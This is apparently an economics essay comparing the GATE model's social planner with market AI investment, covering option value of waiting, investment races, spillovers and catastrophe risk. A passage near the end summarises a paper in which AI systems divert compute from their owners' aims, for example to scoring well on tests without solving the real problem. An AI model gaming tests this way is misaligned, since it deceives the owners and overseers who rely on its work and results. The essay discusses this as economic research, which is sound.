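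The planner's advantage over a reinvestment rule is therefore largest when automation is close, more money speeds up research, suppliers can expand quickly and customers are slow to pay. The first and last conditions conflict somewhat, since AI that is close to doing all work should be easy to sell. Both could still hold for a year or two if businesses took that long to adopt it.

### Published comparisons

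No published study seems to have run the same model under both a planner and a reinvestment rule and reported both arrival dates. Whitfill and colleagues come closest, running one model with two spending paths. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled every seven months.

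In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms depend on experimental compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates over the period, they derive a simple relation:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues compared a continuation of the past compute trend with OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under the slower path, AI that can complete a one-month task with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for 80% reliability. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

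These delays are large because slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. Part of the evidence for the relation comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some levelling off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the test as decisive, and their milestones also fall well short of full automation.

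Comparing dates across whole models is less informative. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. Davidson's model originally gave 2040, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth of compute and algorithms since then. GATE's date is later than this updated one, even though its planner spends $25 trillion in the first year, because its other assumptions offset the effect of its investment rule.

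## Waiting, learning and building in stages

GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in the first year because it is assumed to know what the money will bring. An investor without that knowledge can wait until the prospects are clearer, and economists can calculate the value of being able to wait. They use the term "real option" for an investment that a company may make now, later or never. The name comes from financial options, which give their holders the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

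Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion. A year from now, everyone will know whether customers want the AI that runs in it. If they do, the data centre is worth $180 billion, and if they don't, it is worth $40 billion. The odds are even, so the data centre is worth $110 billion on average, and a company that builds it today has an expected gain of $10 billion. Business schools usually teach that a company should invest whenever the expected value exceeds the cost, and by that rule the company should build today.

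If the company waits a year, it builds only after good news. Good news comes half of the time and brings a gain of $80 billion, so the average gain is $40 billion, or about $36 billion in today's money at a discount rate of 10%. That is about $26 billion more than the company would gain on average by building now. This difference is the option value of waiting, which is what the company gains by being able to decide once it knows more. All of it comes from the bad case, in which the company avoids paying $100 billion for something worth $40 billion.

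The example has the same structure as the widget factory example in Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). Pindyck showed that the factory's owner does better by waiting, even if the owner can hedge against a fall in the price of widgets by selling some in advance. Option value therefore doesn't depend on a fear of losses. It applies to Amazon and Alphabet, which could survive a bad investment, as well as to Anthropic, which Amodei said could go bankrupt over a wrong order.

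The company in the example should build at once only if the data centre costs less than about $52 billion, the chance of good news is above 89%, or it could recover at least $93 billion by selling the data centre in the bad case. Such a high resale price is unlikely. Pindyck gives the example of a steel plant, which only other steelmakers would buy, and they will not pay much when demand for steel has fallen. A data centre full of AI chips would have the same problem if AI disappointed everyone.

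Raising the value of the good outcome does little to favor building at once, because a company that waits still gets that outcome a year later. The value would have to rise from $180 billion to $760 billion before building at once became the better choice. At that point a year's delay costs as much on average as the bad case does. This is unlikely for a company with an ordinary project but normal for a planner who counts $50 trillion a year in wages as the payoff, so uncertainty should hold back GATE's planner much less than it holds back a company.

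### How large the margin has to be

In practice, news arrives all the time, and a company can keep putting off its decision. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982; final version 1986) worked out when such a company should stop waiting. In their model, the project's value V rises and falls at random, as share prices do in standard finance models, and the company can pay a fixed cost I at any moment to get the project.

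The option to invest turns out to be worth a × V^β, where a and β are constants. While V is low, this is more than V − I, the gain from investing now. As V rises, the curve for the option comes down to meet the line V − I and touches it at one point, V*. There the company has nothing more to gain by waiting, and the condition that the two just touch gives

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

Pindyck writes β as

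β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( ((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ² )

Here r is the interest rate, and σ is volatility, the typical size of a year's random percentage change in the project's value. The payout rate δ is what the owner would earn from the finished project in a year, as a share of its value. The owner gives up these earnings by waiting.

With r and δ both at 4% and volatility at 20%, β is exactly 2, and the project has to be worth twice its cost. The formula gives these multiples of cost for other cases, all with an interest rate of 4%:

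| Volatility | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% | Payout rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Pindyck considers volatility of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. Nobody seems to have measured volatility for AI data centres, but 40% does not look excessive in an industry where Amodei could not say whether revenue would grow fivefold or tenfold in a year.

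The reasoning applies to how much a company invests as well as when. In *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (1986), each additional unit of capacity has to be worth its full cost, including the lost chance to decide later. A company with doubts therefore builds only the units that meet this test and delays the rest until it has better news.

For an AI company, much of that news consists of sales. A company that looks far ahead, can borrow freely and has the option to wait while it is unsure of demand will spend more after a good quarter and less after a bad one. Its spending would follow its revenue much as a reinvestment rule predicts, even though it isn't short of money. The two explanations can be told apart by news that doesn't show up in sales, such as a research result that makes full automation look much closer. The company with the option to wait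 would respond at once, before its revenue changed.

### Rivals who do not wait

In the example, the company could wait a year without losing customers to a rival. Suppose instead that a rival builds during that year, and that the company would then get only half of the good outcome, or $90 billion. This is less than the data centre costs, so the company would never build after waiting, and waiting is worth nothing. Building now still gains $10 billion on average if the company is ahead of its rival. More generally, the company does better by building now than by waiting if the delay would reduce the good outcome by more than about a third.

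In the general formula, losing business to rivals faster works like a higher payout rate, and the right-hand column of the table shows how large the effect can be. McDonald and Siegel also consider a project that could suddenly become worthless if a competitor brings out a better product. By their formula, a 10% yearly chance of this lowers the required multiple from 2.0 to about 1.5 when volatility is 20%, and from 3.7 to 2.1 when it is 40%. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, find that the wish to invest before rivals can eliminate the option value. If companies also gain when others invest, uncertainty can speed up investment.

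Investing second has advantages too. *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices* (Dahl and Stokkereit, 2019) models a market that the first company to invest has to itself for a while, but where the second sees how the investment turned out and can copy it more cheaply. At some levels of demand the two companies race to invest, and at others both are reluctant to go first. In the data-centre example, a latecomer that gets only $90 billion but pays $60 billion gains nearly $14 billion on average by waiting, which again beats building first. AI developers can copy a leader's methods and train on its outputs, but they can't copy its data centres.

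Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the racing argument furthest. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

where V is the value of AGI, S is the share left for the follower, π is the chance that the system is safe, I is the leader's cost and D is what a catastrophe would cost each player. A player prefers leading to following once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × π). The catastrophe has dropped out of this condition because both players suffer it equally. Yet the leader can expect a net gain only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π).

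Suppose the follower gets nothing, the chance of safety is 80% and a catastrophe causes losses of ten times the investment. Each player then rushes to deploy once AGI is worth 1.25 times the investment, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 3.75 times. If the losses are a hundred times the investment, the break-even value rises to about 26 times, but players still rush to deploy at 1.25. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

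The result depends on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of disaster. Tan also shows that D would matter again if holding back could keep the world as it is, as in a nuclear standoff.

Tan models the decision to deploy a finished system and leaves the value of waiting to later work. An unused data centre is a loss for its owner but not for the rival, so the cost I stays in the condition for racing. Even if the follower gets nothing, the leader's expected revenue has to cover the investment, so the model is not a theory of reckless capital spending. If the follower keeps a quarter of the value, the threshold for racing doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 times the cost.

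AI companies do not seem to compete in a winner-take-all market. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was about a twentieth of OpenAI's, but by October 2026 its run rate was larger than OpenAI's. Fear of rivals is still a good reason for a company to build sooner than the formula for a lone investor implies. GATE's planner has no rivals, so such fear cannot explain any of the $25 trillion it invests.

### Cheaper chips and hesitant customers

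Falling chip prices make waiting more attractive. In GATE's starting conditions, a dollar buys 27.5% more computing each year, so chips that cost $100 billion today would cost about $78 billion in a year. If everything else in the example stays the same, the gain from waiting rises from $36 billion to $46 billion. The company would wait even if the data centre were certain to be worth $110 billion, because it would gain $29 billion by building next year and only $10 billion by building now.

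This makes the case for delay look too strong, because a chip that sits in a shop earns nothing. Someone who buys a chip for $100 and uses it for a year has about 70% of its capacity left, by GATE's figure for wear, and could replace that capacity for about $55. At a discount rate of 10%, the year's use has cost about $50. A buyer should therefore wait unless the chip earns about half its price in the first year. Chips with customers queuing for them may well manage this, and chips bought for customers who might come later will not. (McDonald and Siegel also solve the case in which the cost changes over time, and there the company should watch the ratio of value to cost.)

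Customers have their own reasons to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a business that can install AI throughout its operations now, run a small pilot, or do nothing for a period. Full installation has a large cost that the business can't recover, and the installed system benefits from only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly but teaches the staff how to use AI. After seeing how much AI has improved, the business can install it or decide not to.

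In Tewari's illustration, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as good, and a rigid system captures a fifth of the improvement. Installing it now is worth −0.10 (in arbitrary units), a pilot 0.12 and waiting 0.01. If AI is expected to become 2.4 times as good, installing now is worth 0.02, the pilot 0.73 and waiting 0.16. Better prospects for AI raise the value of the pilot more than the value of installing now, so this customer has a stronger reason not to commit yet. If the system is instead flexible and captures four-fifths of a 1.8-fold improvement, installing it now is worth 0.36, three times as much as the pilot.

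Tewari, who works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, chose these numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them. If many customers behaved this way, faster progress could reduce AI sales for a time, which under a reinvestment rule would also reduce spending on AI. Hesitant customers lower the payout rate for data-centre builders, because a builder that waits misses few sales.

Sales in 2026 show little sign of such hesitation. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter, largely because of coding tools. Programmers can presumably switch to a better model easily, so they are close to Tewari's flexible case. A hospital or bank that must rebuild its procedures around AI is closer to the rigid case.

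### Long construction and learning by building

Long construction times can make companies less cautious about investing under uncertainty. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models a company, such as an electric utility, that has to serve uncertain demand and pays a penalty for both shortages and idle plant. When a plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty makes the company build later and bigger. When it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and for plausible settings it makes the company build slightly sooner and smaller.

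A utility that waits until demand has clearly arrived will be short of power for the next eight years, and today's demand is a poor guide to demand eight years from now. In 1996, Bar-Ilan and William Strange reached a similar conclusion about timing. Maoz (2008) modified their model in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* and found that with a long enough delay, rising uncertainty first increases investment and then reduces it.

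By this reasoning, uncertainty should discourage orders for chips, which arrive within months, more than it discourages investment in chip factories, which take years to build. But a chip manufacturer, unlike a utility, has no duty to serve every customer, and shortages let it charge more. Building too little is therefore less of a risk for it than for a utility.

A company can also start a long project without committing to all of it. Suppose a data centre takes a year to build, and the company pays $5 billion now for land, permits and a power connection, then $95 billion for everything else at the end of the year. By then it knows whether customers want the AI, and it can abandon the site if they don't. Starting now is worth $33.6 billion on average, slightly more than the $32.9 billion from waiting a year to start. If the first payment is $20 billion, starting now is worth only about $25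 billion, and waiting is better. A cautious company should therefore buy land and power early and chips last.

So far the company has learned about demand by waiting, but it can learn some things only by building. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992), Pindyck separates uncertainty about outside prices from what he calls technical uncertainty, which is about how much time, effort and material a project will need. Outside prices change whether or not the company invests, but technical uncertainty goes away only as the work proceeds.

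If nobody will learn what the data centre is worth until somebody builds one, a company that waits a year gets its $10 billion a year late, which reduces its value to $9 billion. But suppose a data centre a tenth of the size would reveal the value. The company can build that first, for an average gain of $1 billion, and build the other nine-tenths a year later if the result is good. This plan is worth about $34 billion, more than three times as much as building everything at once. If it takes a half-size data centre to reveal the value, the plan is worth $23 billion.

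AI development has a good deal of this kind of uncertainty, since nobody can be sure what a model trained with ten times more compute will do until somebody trains it. But rivals also learn from the result, which brings back the temptation to let someone else go first. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model a research race in which each attempt produces its result only after a delay. In their model, investment falls for a while, stops, and then starts again, but the pauses disappear if the delay is short enough. Spending on AI could therefore rise and fall in the same way even if investors' long-term expectations had not changed.

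### GATE with a planner who has doubts

GATE's optional uncertainty setting lets the planner learn by building. The user lists several candidate curves, each relating the training compute of the largest model to the share of tasks that AI can do, and gives each curve a probability. In *GATE*, all the curves rise together at first. One continues to 100%, and each of the others levels off at a share the user chooses.

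The planner then picks the spending that maximises average welfare across the candidates:

G(f₁) × U(x, f₁) + G(f₂) × U(x, f₂) + …

where G(f) is the probability of a candidate curve f, x is the spending plan and U is the household's welfare if that curve is the true one. After each larger training run, the planner compares the tasks that AI can now do with the curves. It discards any curve that does not fit and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. The program prepares a separate plan for each set of curves that could survive, so the planner takes its own future learning into account.

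Suppose the planner sees a 25% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, a 25% chance that it stops at 60%, and a 50% chance that it reaches all tasks. These probabilities stay the same until AI passes 30%. The chance of full automation then jumps to two-thirds, and it jumps to 100% when AI passes 60%. A real investor would probably learn more gradually, from benchmarks and research results as well as from automated work.

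Epoch AI made the curve that reaches full automation the true one in every simulation because it wanted to study the transition to AGI. The planner may assign some probability to an early stop, but automation never stops early in the simulations, so any surprise is favorable. If the planner gives even odds to a stop at 30%, the simulation shows only the outcome in which AI goes further. For anyone who shares those odds, the model's arrival date applies only if automation continues past 30%.

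The setting also leaves out uncertainty about how much compute full automation would require, which is probably the uncertainty that matters most for timelines. The candidate curves differ in where they level off but not in how much compute they require before that point, so a planner who gives full automation a 50% chance still knows exactly how much training compute it would take.

Potlogea and Ho ran the model with even odds that automation stops at 30% and with the research wedge set to 10. Initial AI investment fell from 24% of GWP to about 15%, or from $25 trillion to about $16 trillion. The wedge alone had hardly changed investment, so most of the fall seems to come from the planner's uncertainty about whether automation will continue past 30%.

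A 50% chance of failure removes only about a third of the investment because the planner's bad case is not very bad. By GATE's formula, unlimited AI work on 30% of tasks could still raise output by about 80% with the same ordinary capital. In the data-centre example, by contrast, the bad case destroys more than half of the money, and waiting has option value only because it can avoid that loss. A curve that levelled off at 12% or 15% of tasks would be a harder test of how much the planner's investment depends on its confidence, but Potlogea and Ho do not report one.

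They also ran the model with a third obstacle, which stops workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three obstacles, GWP grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth passes 30% a year around full automation, compared with roughly 50% to 70% automation in the default run.

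The 12% figure is less informative about uncertainty than it seems. At 40% automation, AI has already passed the point where the planner thought it might stop, so the planner is again certain about the future. The wedge and the stranded workers still slow growth, as does the smaller stock of chips and research that the planner built up while it had doubts. Within the model, the run is good evidence that growth stays rapid despite several obstacles at once, but it does not show how a planner would invest if doubts lasted until full automation was close.

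### Tenfold steps and longer lead times

Epoch AI made a different argument about uncertainty in a 2025 newsletter on why compute growth would slow, drawing on earlier research by Yafah Edelman. Investors do not know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. So they are likely to increase compute about tenfold at a time and see what each step earns before deciding on the next. The newsletter cites the disbelief of investors and chipmakers when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

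Each step also takes longer than the last, because a larger purchase runs into slower parts of the supply chain. These are Epoch AI's estimates of the lead time, from planning a new AI model to deploying it:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
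| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times therefore grow by about a year with each tenfold increase. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and its spending on compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected one around 2035. (The same text later gives the increase as eight months for each tenfold step, and allows that it may be only four.)

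Most of this five-year delay comes from the pauses between steps. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so a company that ordered everything in advance would wait less than two extra years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay because it adds up the extra lead time from each step, which makes sense if investors wait for the results of one step before paying for the next.

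Here Epoch AI's argument is at odds with the one about electric utilities, in which long construction times made a company less inclined to wait for information. The two models differ in where the information comes from. The utility learns about demand whether or not it builds, so it loses by delaying. Epoch AI's investors learn mainly from their own finished projects, so they learn less often when lead times are longer. Actual AI investors learn in both ways. They learn something every month from sales of existing models, but they can find out what a larger model will earn only from a larger model.

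The newsletter mentions several ways the slowdown could be smaller. Benchmarks might come to predict earnings, so investors wouldn't have to wait for deployment. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built the Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years would have been typical. Developers can also keep increasing their largest training runs about fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute.

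If spending reaches $1 trillion in 2035 instead of 2030, full automation is delayed by less than five years, because spending still grows about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold on the faster path. If efficiency improves fourfold a year and full automation needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, the delay is only about ten months. It would be longer if slower spending also slowed research on algorithms, as Epoch AI expects.

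The slowdown has not appeared so far. Epoch AI's own figures from November 2026 show compute spending growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, faster than the 2.2-fold trend that the newsletter expected to weaken. This is only a partial test, because the data centres that opened in 2026 mostly fall under the table's lead times of one to three years. New chip factories take four or five years, and that delay would start to hold companies back only later in the decade.

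The evidence is weaker for the idea that investors pause between steps. Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases worth about eleven times its yearly revenue, and will have to pay for much of that capacity whatever its next models earn. When it ran short of compute in May, it avoided the lead time by renting a finished data centre from xAI, but the world as a whole cannot do that. If compute growth slows in the next few years, late factories and power plants seem a more likely cause than investors waiting to see how the last step turned out.

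## A social planner's investment and a competitive market's

Even when GATE's planner has doubts about automation, it invests many times what companies spend. Another difference is that companies invest for their owners, while the planner invests for everyone. An economic theorem gives conditions under which this second difference doesn't matter, but AI research violates them in ways that can make private investment either too high or too low.

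### When companies would copy the planner

Under the first welfare theorem, the market outcome is efficient if markets are complete and perfectly competitive and people affect each other only through prices. An outcome is efficient if no reallocation could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Markets are complete if people can trade every good for every date and circumstance, including insurance against any event. Competition is perfect if no buyer or seller is big enough to move a price. GATE has a single representative household, so its efficient outcome is the one the planner would choose.

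Suppose a chip costs $100, does $130 worth of work over the next year and is then worthless. The planner buys it if the household would give up $100 of consumption now for $130 in a year. In a market, a company borrows $100 and buys the chip if the interest rate is below 30%, and the household lends if that rate makes up for the wait. The company therefore buys the chip in the same cases as the planner, without knowing anything about the household's welfare.

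Once someone has found an algorithm, by contrast, everyone else can use it at no extra cost. If any company could copy the model in Amodei's example, competition would push its revenue down from $4 billion to the $1 billion it costs to run, and its developer would not recover the money spent on training. Private research therefore needs something that limits competition, such as secrecy, patents or a head start. Markets are also incomplete, since no AI company can buy insurance that pays out if its revenue arrives a year late.

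Epoch AI published a review of the model by the economist Ben Golub, who suggested telling readers about this connection. He wrote that, apart from the external effects of research, the planner's solution is also the market's if markets are complete enough. With good enough markets for intellectual property, this could hold even for research. Golub admired the model and recommended publication, but noted that it leaves out gaps between private and social returns. He considered these the easiest thing for others to add and thought they could have large effects on timelines.

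In *GATE*, Epoch AI presents the planner's path as a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive, but warns of a "substantial upward bias" because the planner counts every benefit of research. It also lists the absence of competing firms among the model's main limitations.

### Why companies might invest too little

When a company improves its algorithms, some of the benefit goes to rivals who learn how it was done. Patel told Amodei that very few technologies spread as fast as progress in AI algorithms. Skilled workers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) estimates that spillovers from the inflow of AI talent raise firms' productivity by about 0.5%, compared with 2% to 3% for earlier information technology. But AI specialists were only about 0.2% of the workforce, while IT workers were about 2%, so the AI spillover is about twice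 as large relative to the number of workers.

Users also keep part of the gain. The blog post *what ai is actually worth* discusses a March 2026 Stanford survey of how much Americans value generative AI. The average answer was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. Using the median answer of $11.40 would give $16 billion. Modellers can't yet use such surveys to determine how much of AI's value companies fail to collect.

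Economic theory gives a rough idea. Amodei expects AI to remain an industry of three or four firms, like cloud computing, because entry takes perhaps $100 billion and rare expertise. He referred to the Cournot model, in which each firm decides how much to sell, given what the others sell, and the price adjusts. With a straight-line demand curve and a constant running cost per unit, the model divides the greatest possible gain from a technology like this:

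| Number of firms | Firms' profit | Users' gain | Lost because firms sell too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| 10 | 17% | 83% | 1% |

Amodei's conclusion that margins stay above zero holds for any small number of firms. He added that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which should help margins further. Patel objected that a developer's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives, so the margin would disappear within months if the developer stopped improving its model. Amodei disagreed, but accepted that profits could vanish throughout the economy if AI became able to build AI.

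Positive margins give firms a reason to do research, but not the planner's reason. Three firms with the same technology collect only 38% of its possible value between them, so even an investor who owned all three would undervalue it by a factor of 2.7. (Firms that can charge each customer a different price collect more.)

The last column shows the loss when a monopolist limits its sales. In this example, it sells half the efficient amount because selling more would lower the price of everything it sells. A monopolist may also be slow to replace a product that is already profitable. In *Invention and Innovation Under Alternative Market Structures*, Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert found that a monopoly develops technology more slowly than is efficient. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE may exaggerate how fast the digital workforce grows because it leaves out market power.

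### A race that costs more than it is worth

Companies can also invest too much, because a company that takes a customer from a rival counts the whole sale as a gain. If the rival's product was nearly as good, society gains very little.

Suppose two firms compete for a market that will bring the winner $100 billion in profit and the loser nothing. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend $10 billion, each has an even chance and expects to gain $40 billion after costs. But a firm that raises its spending to $20 billion wins two times out of three and expects about $47 billion, so neither stays at $10 billion. They stop at $25 billion each, where spending more or less would lower a firm's expected gain. Together they spend $50 billion, although one of them would win the same $100 billion if both spent less.

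More spending also brings AI sooner, which has some value. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, doubling the combined budget brings arrival forward by half a year, and at an interest rate of 10% this makes the prize worth 5% more. For n firms, the total they spend is then

total spending / prize = (n − 1 + a) / n

where a is the percentage by which the prize gains value when total spending rises by 1%, here about 0.07. Two firms spend 54% of the prize and three spend 69%, while a single owner with no rivals would spend only 7%. In dollars, the two firms spend about $54 billion, and the single owner would spend about $6 billion. The race brings the technology 19 months earlier, but the extra $48 billion raises the value of the prize by only about $14 billion.

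Whether society loses from the race depends on how much everyone besides the winner gains. If the technology's total value is more than about seven times the winner's profit, even two racing firms spend too little. When a monopoly faces a straight-line demand curve, users gain half as much as the firm, so total value is only 1.5 times profit. The ratio could exceed seven if the winner's discoveries soon spread to everyone.

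Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, showed that competition in research can raise innovation above the social optimum, and that firms may do research too fast while taking too few risks. They also found that competition in the existing product market reduces innovation compared with monopoly. More competition can therefore raise or lower research spending, depending on whether firms compete to develop the next product or to sell the current one.

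Two 2026 papers apply the argument to AI. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each large firm does best to invest heavily whatever its rivals do, because falling behind could destroy it while overinvesting only costs it money. *The AI investment race* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, models a contest in which the winner takes most of the market and firms commit more capital than the social returns justify. Both papers explain how spending could be excessive, but the conclusion depends on their assumptions about what firms gain by winning and lose by falling behind. If several developers share the market, as Amodei expects, a firm that comes second still earns something, so the incentive to race is weaker.

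### How economists add up the two sides

Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, built a growth model with forces that push research both below and above the best level. Companies tend to do too little because they don't collect the full value of their inventions and their discoveries help later researchers, but replacing each other's products and duplicating each other's work push them toward too much. With realistic settings, the model's economy typically does too little research, except when duplication is strong and real interest rates are also high. Jones and Williams (1998) had earlier estimated, in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, that the best level of research spending is at least two to four times the actual level.

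AI may be closer to the exceptions than most industries are. Several developers pursue similar ideas in secret, so some duplication is likely. In GATE, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only about a third, which is consistent with duplication. If AI produced very rapid growth, interest rates would probably also rise.

More recent estimates for the whole economy also suggest that there is too little research. An influential 2013 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put the social return to research at 55.0% and the private return at 20.7%. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) uses a different measure of welfare and finds that the social return is 6.24 times the private return for 831 innovating firms. That figure already accounts for business stealing. For a typical innovation, the paper counts about three-quarters of the profit that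 rivals lose as a cost to society, because those rivals were selling goods worth more than they cost to make.

These firms mostly weren't racing to build one technology, so the ratio of 6.24 may not apply to AI developers. It is still reasonable to assume that companies do too little research unless specific evidence shows that AI is an exception. The current spending boom isn't enough evidence, since spending can be large and still fall short of what the technology is worth.

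### Why GATE's research wedge changes so little

GATE's research wedge is meant to capture the shortfall in private research. The user chooses a number ξ, by default 8 and normally between 2 and 20, and the planner then behaves as if only 1/ξ of its research spending had any effect. For software, the growth it expects is

expected growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × (R_S / ξ)^0.14

and the formula for hardware has the same form. Because the exponent is so small, a wedge of 10 lowers expected growth by only 28%. If the planner valued progress as much as before, it would cut its research budget by about 31%.

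Epoch AI's documentation isn't consistent about this. In one place, the planner underestimates the returns to research by the full factor ξ, which would cut the research budget by 93% for a wedge of 10. Elsewhere, the printed formula for the effect of an extra dollar lacks a factor of 1/ξ. Taken literally, the formula would make research look more rewarding as the wedge increased.

The milder reading would explain why Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge alone barely changes investment in 2025. Another, simpler reason is that the wedge doesn't apply to chips. The planner still counts everything that a new data centre will produce, and spending on computing hardware alone may exceed 10% of world output in the first year. The wedge may even encourage the planner to buy chips sooner, because a planner that expects chips and algorithms to improve more slowly has less to gain by waiting for better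 ones.

There is good reason to treat chips differently, because only one user at a time can run a given chip at full capacity, so its owner can charge for the use, as the welfare theorem requires. But some of those chips train models, and a trained model is closer to an algorithm, because rivals can train their own systems on its outputs and learn from its success which methods work. The wedge leaves out this spillover, although training is one of the largest costs of AI development.

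The wedge also misrepresents why companies invest too little. GATE's program first finds the best plan for a planner who underestimates how productive research is, then runs that plan in an economy where research has its true productivity. Progress beats expectations every year, but the planner never revises the plan. A real company may know exactly how productive its research is and still spend too little because others will get most of the benefit. It would also buy more chips when the technology improved.

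Potlogea and Ho's test therefore provides little evidence about how much a market would invest. To estimate that, GATE would need to include companies that collect only part of the value of their models and try to take customers from one another.

### Harms that nobody counts

GATE's planner cares only about consumption, so it ignores any increase in the risk of catastrophe from AI development. A company considers only the part of that risk that would fall on its owners. Golub pointed out that AI research could lead to a loss of control over weapons, biological hazards or political instability. He argued that it is therefore not obvious that the world does too little AI research.

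AI companies raise costs for others when they compete for resources, but this differs from increasing the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody charges them for. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes some evidence that AI spending crowds out other activity. When data centres drive up the price of electricity or the wages of engineers, AI companies pay more too, and in a competitive market this is how resources move to where they are worth most.

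Even a small increase in that risk can outweigh the benefit of speed. Counting wages alone, reaching full automation in nine years instead of ten is worth about $31 trillion today. If a catastrophe in ten years ended all output for good, the present value of the loss would be about $1,300 trillion, at today's output and a discount rate of 5%. Automating a year sooner would then not be worthwhile if it raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2.3 percentage points. This calculation puts no value on human lives beyond what people produce.

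Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how far racing companies might exceed the research share that is best for them jointly. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all the companies, but each company ignores its rivals' losses. In the model, three racing companies finish the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them all to the jointly best share, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%.

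By Gan's formula, stretching the takeoff to 69 months would require cutting research's share of computing power from 50% to less than 0.1%. Halving the share to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.1, because companies have more chips by the time they reach each stage.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the intensity of competition so that companies choose the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that companies really race this hard. Its common rule also leaves out what users would gain from faster progress and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies, so the social optimum could be shorter or longer than 69 months. But at racing speed, one extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points, which by the calculation above would nearly justify waiting a whole year.

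Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, so the racing stops. Spillovers, which lead to too little research in an ordinary industry, would be useful here because they remove the reward for being first.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies another uncounted risk. In its model, AI systems divert some of their computing power from the work their owners want, for example to scoring well on tests without solving the real problem. The more they divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits every firm becomes. Each investor treats this risk as given, so firms can build too much AI capacity. When they do, a small cut by all of them would make people better off.

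Pinter also constructs a two-industry example in which the result reverses. Expanding AI in one industry makes the second industry's product scarcer and more valuable, so AI systems in the second industry spend more of their time on useful work. Total diversion falls, and people would gain from more investment. So uncounted harms can justify spending less than the market does, but they don't always.

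### What this does to arrival dates

If we count only the benefits of AI, companies probably invest less than the planner would, so full automation comes later, though the delay is likely to be modest. Jones and Williams estimate that the best level of spending on research in general is two to four times what companies choose. If the same is true of AI and efficiency improves fourfold a year, the formula ln(m) / ln(e), where m is the spending multiple and e is the yearly efficiency multiple, gives a delay of six months to a year.

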